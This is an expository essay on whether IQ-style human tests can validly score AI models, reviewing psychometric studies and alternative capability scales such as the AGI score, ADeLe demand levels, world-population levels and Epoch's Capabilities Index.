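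The third premise is that the trait may not exist in a machine, or may take a different form. Psychologists developed the idea of personality to describe how people think, feel and behave, and a trait such as anxiety may have no meaning for a language model. The comparison with a pulse seems less convincing for ability, because a robot arm has no pulse but a model can solve a puzzle. In this respect, ability is more like speed, which a stopwatch can measure for a runner, a horse or a car even though they move in different ways.

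But seconds are the same for all three, while IQ points depend on how a group of people performed. The comparison with speed therefore supports reporting that a model solved 30 of 35 puzzles, but not claiming that it has the ability that 30 correct answers would indicate in a person.

It follows from these premises, as Sühr and colleagues conclude, that nobody can treat a model's score as equivalent to a person's without first showing that the test is invariant. Their argument doesn't fully support their slogan, since human tests can still be useful as plain sets of problems. They accept this, and say that comparing models with people on such tests can offer valuable insights.

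Sühr and colleagues also describe how researchers can avoid the problem by using tests only to rank models. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two famous image-recognition benchmarks, models' accuracy changed considerably but their order stayed much the same. According to Sühr and colleagues, rankings are this stable only among models trained on the same data, so the result is weak evidence of how models compare with people.

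The same score can also mean different things for two AI models. The knowledge benchmark MMLU has 1,763 questions about law and 303 about chemistry. Training a model on legal questions will therefore raise its average score much more than training it on chemistry questions, though neither obviously makes the model more intelligent.

### Questionnaires that didn't match behavior

One way to check whether a test works for models is to compare their scores with their behavior. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, giving 17 models standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Unlike ability tests, these questionnaires have no right answers. Respondents rate how far they agree with statements such as "It can never be right to kill a human being."

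To measure behavior, the researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women and checked the letters for stereotyped language. They also asked the models to recommend neighborhoods to Black and white people moving to American cities, and to give advice on everyday moral dilemmas.

The questionnaire scores correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models that scored higher for sexism tended to score higher for racism, with a correlation of 0.47, although with only 17 models the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 0.8. But the scores predicted behavior poorly, and on sexism and racism, models with better scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, got a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with praise for their warmth and generosity.

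The answers also depended on details that hardly affect people. When the researchers listed the answer options in reverse order, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer to only 19% of the items on sexism.

Some of the mismatch may come from the measures of behavior, since praising a woman's warmth is at most a mild sign of sexism. Jung and colleagues also suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger a model's safety training, whereas a request for a reference letter doesn't. Safety training would not affect an IQ test in the same way, because learning which opinions are acceptable doesn't help a model complete a pattern. The study is more relevant as a warning about method, because the questionnaires correlated with one another as expected and still failed to predict behavior.

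Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, report a more favorable result. They gave four older models a questionnaire about Amazon's product recommendations. It was not an ability test, but the answers mostly met the usual criteria for validity. However, the researchers started each run with a random answer and let the model see its earlier answers. A model that only kept its answers consistent with the earlier ones would have produced similar correlations, so this is weak evidence that the questionnaire measured an attitude.

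### Judging a score by what it predicts

Defenders of IQ scores for AI can answer much of this by pointing out that a test can be useful even if nobody knows what happens inside the test-taker. Binet could look for struggling pupils without knowing how a child's brain solves a puzzle. Armies and employers later adopted such tests largely because the scores predicted how recruits would do. If models with higher IQ scores also did better work, a buyer could reasonably use the scores without settling whether the models reason as people do.

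This defense is sound, but it requires new evidence. A prediction from an IQ score has the form

expected performance = *a* + *b* × IQ

and researchers estimated *a* and *b* from people. Even between groups of people, psychologists check whether the same values fit both. For AI systems, they would have to estimate them from scratch.

Professional exams show why a score may not imply the same things about a machine as about a person. GPT-4 drew wide attention for passing the American bar exam. A person who passes that exam will very rarely invent a court case, but Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing fake cases that an AI system had generated. The exam predicts careful citation in people partly because law schools teach that skill along with the law, whereas a model can learn the law without learning to cite carefully.

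No published study appears to relate AI systems' IQ scores to how well they do real work. Even if the scores predicted work quality well, with a correlation of 0.8, two models with the same score would typically differ by most of a standard deviation in work quality.

*There is no IQ for AI*, written when GPT-4 was among the best models, argues that an IQ score for an AI system could not predict much. It accepts that an IQ of 150 is some indication of how easily a person will learn new skills, but argues that AI systems have no equivalent because their abilities "have always come in the wrong order". Computers mastered chess long before they could hold a conversation, and language models could write rhyming poetry while still failing to count the letter *i* in "inconspicuous". The post's main concern is that people who imagine AI improving along a single scale may expect to see dangerous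 abilities coming, and put off acting until it is too late.

Several commenters objected that the post confuses two questions. One is whether a model that beats others at one task will usually beat them at other tasks. The commenters thought it would, since larger models with more training data tend to be better at nearly everything, and the factor studies largely support this. The other is whether a model that can do one thing can also do the other things that a person with that skill usually can. The post's examples show that it often can't, but they aren't evidence against the correlation between tasks across models.

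One commenter added that the safety argument may work the other way around, because if dangerous abilities are closely correlated, they are likely to appear together, with less warning than if they appeared one at a time.

To test predictive validity, researchers could give a set of models an offline IQ test, have professionals grade the models' work without knowing which model produced it, and see whether the IQ scores predict the grades better than the models' release dates and prices do. They would need about 30 reasonably independent models to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. A positive result would justify using the scores to choose between models. To compare the models with human employees, the researchers would also have to have people take the test and do the same work.

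## Human-referenced scales that do without a single IQ

Several research groups have looked for ways to describe what an AI system can do without giving it an IQ. Most compare the system with people and report each ability separately. Epoch AI instead gives each model a single number that isn't based on a comparison with people.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

Of these scales, the one in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is closest to a Wechsler test. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of their mental abilities. It scores ten broad abilities from the CHC model out of 10 points each and adds up the points, so 100% means AGI.

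| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

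The zeros for storage mean that neither model could keep what it learned from recent experience. Retrieval includes avoiding made-up facts.

This score fixes one fault of a composite IQ, in which a score of 160 in one ability can offset a score of 70 in another. A model gets full marks for mathematics once it matches a well-educated adult, and even proving the Riemann hypothesis would not raise its mathematics score further.

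Below that cap, strengths still offset weaknesses because the total is an average. A system with nine perfect abilities and no long-term memory would score 90%, the same as a system that scored 90% on every ability. The total also depends on the choice to weight all abilities equally. GPT-5 would score 66% if knowledge, reading and mathematics counted double, and 50% if working memory, memory storage and vision counted double instead.

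*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposes a stricter total, made from the same ten scores. It uses the generalized mean,

*M*<sub>p</sub> = (Σ*s*<sub>i</sub><sup>p</sup> ÷ *n*)<sup>1/p</sup>

where the *s*<sub>i</sub> are the *n* ability scores. With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more, and as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. The proposed total is the average of *M*<sub>p</sub> over all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. The argument for it is partly that 24% is closer than 57% to GPT-5's results on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18%. That is weak support, since a share of puzzles solved and a share of an adult's abilities have no common unit. The stricter averages are also very sensitive to the weakest ability. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 3 points out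 of 10, its ordinary average would rise by three percentage points, but its geometric mean would go from about 16% to 54%.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits Hendrycks and colleagues with taking their list of abilities from an established theory, so they can't revise it to suit themselves. But they still had to decide how to adapt the human tests, how to weight the abilities, and what memory and input to allow. The score also has no norm sample, so 57% doesn't correspond to any share of people. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks that anyone can grade by hand rather than a fixed set of questions, which makes the definition hard to train for but leaves room for two graders to disagree.

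### Ten percentiles and no total

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, object that existing frameworks lack robust comparisons with people. Their own plan, written at Google DeepMind, would supply them in three steps:

1. Testers give the AI system a broad set of tasks for each of ten mental faculties.
2. They give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school.
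3. For each faculty, they report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms.

Eight of the faculties are perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight. The tasks should be secret, outsiders should check them, and some should be easy for people.

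In principle, this meets many of the objections to TrackingAI and AI IQ. People and machines take the same test under the same conditions, and a good result in reasoning can't hide a bad one in perception. It is still an open question whether a task measures the same ability in people and machines, and Burnell and colleagues avoid it by looking only at what a system achieves, not how.

Percentiles can be misleading on easy tasks, though. Suppose the testers ask for the number of objects in each of 20 photographs, and 90% of the adults get every one right. A system that makes a single mistake outperforms at most 10% of the sample, and a system that gets 15 wrong might outperform nobody. The two are at most ten percentile points apart, although the first can count and the second can't. An IQ test leaves such tasks out, but a percentile on them makes one mistake look like a serious deficit.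 At the top of the scale, norms are based on few people, as usual, and two systems that both outperform everyone in the sample get the same result.

Each percentile also combines results from many tasks. Counting objects in pictures would presumably fall under perception, where good results on speech and faces could offset a poor result on counting.

According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the human median in all ten faculties is likely to do well in many real situations. This standard is higher than it sounds, because if the ten faculties correlate at 0.5 in people, only about one person in 11 meets it.

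The plan has not yet produced a score. Burnell and colleagues show profiles of three hypothetical systems and say that good tests are missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also consider many existing benchmarks unsuitable because their questions are public.

### Rating the questions instead of ranking the test-takers

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a method that rates a question's difficulty from its content, whereas IQ tests get difficulty from the number of people who fail the question. ADeLe rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 dimensions. Eleven are abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and attention, and five are fields of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how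 long a competent person would need to answer it. A puzzle about what somebody falsely believes might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The fullest account of the method is a preprint with the same title by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025). They wrote a rubric for every dimension, with three sample questions for each level, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86, on average, with the consensus ratings of five people.

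To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, the researchers take the questions at each level for which no other demand is higher, and calculate the share the model answers correctly. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to these shares. The model's ability is roughly the level at which the curve passes 50%, which was 4.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

That model answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 science questions correctly. If the researchers added 500 copies of each level-5 question to the set, its percentage would fall below 40%, but neither the curve nor the score of 4.3 would change. That score also doesn't depend on which other models took the test. An AI system's IQ, by contrast, depends on the norm sample and on how many easy questions the test contains.

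ADeLe relies on the same assumption as examiners who skip the easy questions on Wechsler's tests, that a test-taker does better on less demanding questions than on more demanding ones. Its falling curve would badly describe a model that solved hard counting problems but failed simple ones.

### How well demand levels predict success

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would get right. For each of 15 models, they trained a simple statistical predictor on the model's past results, using the 18 ratings and a nineteenth for how hard the answer is to guess. They measured the predictor's success by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen question the model gets right than to a randomly chosen question it gets wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

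| What the predictor uses | New questions, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The full text, read by a specially trained Llama model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A numerical summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The ratings are most reliable on unfamiliar material, which is where a buyer needs them. An average score can't predict which unfamiliar questions a system will answer correctly, because it assigns every question the same chance of success. An IQ has the same limitation unless the buyer also knows how hard each question is.

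The last row shows that three features that have little to do with any mental ability, such as whether the question is multiple-choice, account for much of the predictive power. Without those three, the predictor still reaches 0.83, 0.80 and 0.73, so the ability and knowledge ratings aren't redundant.

Predictions of GPT-4o's performance had an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that predictions for models like GPT-4o are about 88% accurate on new tasks. This seems to be a misreading of the 0.88, which applies to familiar tasks and, as an AUROC, isn't the percentage of correct predictions.

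None of these predictors uses the ability profile itself. In the supplement to the *Nature* article, Zhou and colleagues also try predicting from the profile alone. For each dimension they subtract the question's demand *d* from the model's ability *a* and convert the difference into a probability:

*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(*a* − *d*)</sup>)

A model with an ability of 5 is given a 0.73 probability of success on a demand of 4. With an ability of 2 and a demand of 5, the probability is 0.05. The prediction for each question is the average of these probabilities and the guessability rating. The best AUROC was 0.76, but the abilities were apparently estimated from the same questions, so it would probably be lower on new ones.

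This experiment also bears on how far strengths make up for weaknesses. The ordinary average and the geometric mean both gave 0.74, and a mean between the two did best. A weak ability hurts somewhat more than an ordinary average implies, but the choice of average made little difference to the predictions.

ADeLe's main gap is that it covers only text, so it can't detect a model's failure to count objects in a picture. It also has few questions at level 5 or above, and OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the preprint, answered many of those correctly. Newer models would need harder questions. Zhou and colleagues propose adding a second rubric for levels 5 to 10 without changing the lower levels.

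### Levels tied to the whole of humanity

ADeLe's levels were meant to relate to people as well. In the supplement, level *l* stands for a question that at least one of 10<sup>*l*</sup> randomly chosen people has a 95% chance of answering correctly. If a share *p* of humanity can answer it, the chance that all 10<sup>*l*</sup> people fail is (1 − *p*) to the power 10<sup>*l*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

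*p* ≈ 3 ÷ 10<sup>*l*</sup>

About 3 in 100 people should therefore be able to answer a level-2 question correctly, and about 3 in 100,000 a level-5 question. But GPT-4o assigned the levels from written rubrics, and nobody had counted how many people answer the questions correctly.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, set out to check the levels against real results. They define the level of a question as

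*L* = −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*)

where *p* is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and *B* is the base. With *B* = 10, each level is ten times rarer than the one below. About 2.3% of people have an IQ above 130, and a question that 2.3% of people can answer has a level of 1.64. The rarity of an IQ of 145 corresponds to 2.87, and that of 160 to 4.50.

These figures compare rarity but don't convert one scale into the other, because *p* is the success rate on a question, not a person's rank. About 5.5 million people speak Finnish, so a simple question in Finnish has a level of about 3.2. Being able to answer it is rarer than having an IQ of 145, yet any Finnish schoolchild can do it.

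The scale has advantages over IQ. It has a meaningful zero, at questions that everybody can answer, so it has room for simple tasks. Its reference group is all of humanity rather than Americans of a certain age. That group includes babies and people with dementia, however, so "human level" is easier to reach than it sounds. The scale ends at 9.9, the level of a question that only one person in eight billion can answer, and it assigns no level to questions that no living person can answer.

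No test has ever had a representative sample of humanity. Romero and colleagues used five sources, and left out every question that needs a picture:

- PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds.
- TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science for pupils of about 10 and 14.
- ICAR, a free set of reasoning puzzles taken mostly by students and Americans.
- UK Biobank, which gave a two-minute reasoning test to some 168,000 British adults aged 40 to 69.
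- ReliabilityBench, with answers from 189 residents of Britain and the United States.

Language models then estimate from these groups' results what share of all humans would answer each question correctly. The prompt includes the question, a description of the people who took the test, and how many succeeded. For example, 19% of the pupils correctly answered a PISA question about the length of a man's stride, and the model has to adjust that figure for age, schooling, forgetting, health and so on.

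They tested the procedure where the right answer was known, giving five language models a subgroup's success rate and asking for the rate in the full sample. On ICAR the models' average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, an improvement on the 7-point error from using the subgroup's rate unadjusted. On TIMSS the models did no better than making no adjustment, and mostly did worse. Their errors were 12 to 16 points and their estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.53 to 0.71, while using one country's rate for all countries gave an average error of 13 points and a correlation of 0.83.

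The method did especially badly with some countries. The correlation was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 in another that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues interpret this as the method getting predictably worse with cultural distance. Even if the decline is predictable, it is a problem for a scale meant to represent humanity, because most people live outside the English-speaking countries.

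Estimating success rates for the world population is also harder than the step the researchers could check. On ICAR, one model's estimates for the world differed from the reported success rates by 17 points on average, and another's by 34. No true figure exists, so nobody can say which is closer, but the two models' estimates must differ by at least 17 points on average.

ADeLe's levels don't seem to be comparable across dimensions. Romero and colleagues estimated that each additional level makes success about 32 times rarer for task length, 17 times for attention, 5 times for knowledge, 1.7 times for quantitative reasoning and 1.3 times for spatial reasoning. Going from level 1 to level 5 would then make success about a million times rarer for length but only two and a half times rarer for spatial reasoning. Each factor comes from a straight line through at most five averages, and the hardest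 levels had few questions, so the values could change a lot. Still, a model with an ability of 5 in both length and spatial reasoning can hardly be equally far ahead of people on both.

### One number and no people

Epoch AI takes the opposite approach with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It relies on item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on one scale. Here the test-takers are AI models, and whole benchmarks take the place of questions. Epoch AI gives the formula as

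expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

*C* is the model's capability, or ECI. *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, which is the capability at which a model should score 50%. The slope *α* determines how quickly scores rise around that point. For example, the benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. As ECI increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

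Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a large table of results. Models don't all need to have taken every benchmark, because overlapping results link them, just as shared questions link two classes that sit different exams. This method is a clear improvement on AI IQ's hand-drawn curves. Epoch AI also publishes a 90% range for each model.

ECI scores look like IQs, and Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because both try to capture a broad ability behind many tasks. But an IQ of 130 means that about 2.3% of people score higher, while an ECI of 130 means that a model is as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI fixed that model at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to get convenient numbers, and could have used 0 and 1 instead. No human results go into the calculation, so an ECI can't show whether a model is better or worse than a person at anything.

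Because the index doesn't use human norms, it can keep ranking models after they have all passed the best people. According to Epoch AI, a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That holds within the formula, where 10 points always multiply the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. But Zhou and colleagues note that some specialists argue that stretching or squeezing such a scale can give an equally valid model, so the equal steps are partly a convention.

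The ECI rates a benchmark's difficulty by how hard it is for AI models. If Epoch AI added a clock-reading benchmark on which the best models get half the answers right, the ECI would rate it as harder than many mathematics benchmarks. A weakness that all models share therefore raises the benchmark's difficulty rating instead of lowering the models' scores.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) shares the main fault of a single IQ. Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialized models may score low despite being very capable in their field, so it also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as would be expected of a model with a general ECI of 160.

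### One model on five scales

A hypothetical model solves mathematics problems that only one person in 100,000 could solve, but miscounts the objects in half of a set of photographs, each of which 95% of people count correctly. In everything else it matches a well-educated adult.

| Scale | Its mathematics | Its counting | Overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score | 10 out of 10, the same as for an educated adult | At most a few points lost under visual processing | Above 90% |
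| Google DeepMind's framework | A high percentile in problem solving, if enough of the tasks are mathematical | A lower percentile in perception, depending on how many tasks involve counting | None |
| ADeLe | Probably 5 or more in quantitative reasoning | Nothing, because all questions are text | None |
| World-population levels (base 10) | Level 5 | Close to level 0, if the scale included pictures | None |
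| Epoch Capabilities Index | A mathematics index above its general ECI | Little or nothing, unless Epoch AI includes a counting benchmark | One number, with no human equivalent |

The counting failure fits best in DeepMind's framework or the world-population levels, but DeepMind's framework has no results yet and the world-population levels don't include pictures. Among published scores, the closest to a warning is the 4 out of 10 that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for visual processing, though their visual tasks don't include counting. A warehouse manager would learn more from Roboflow's counting benchmark, which reports how many pictures each model got right and makes no claim about abilities.
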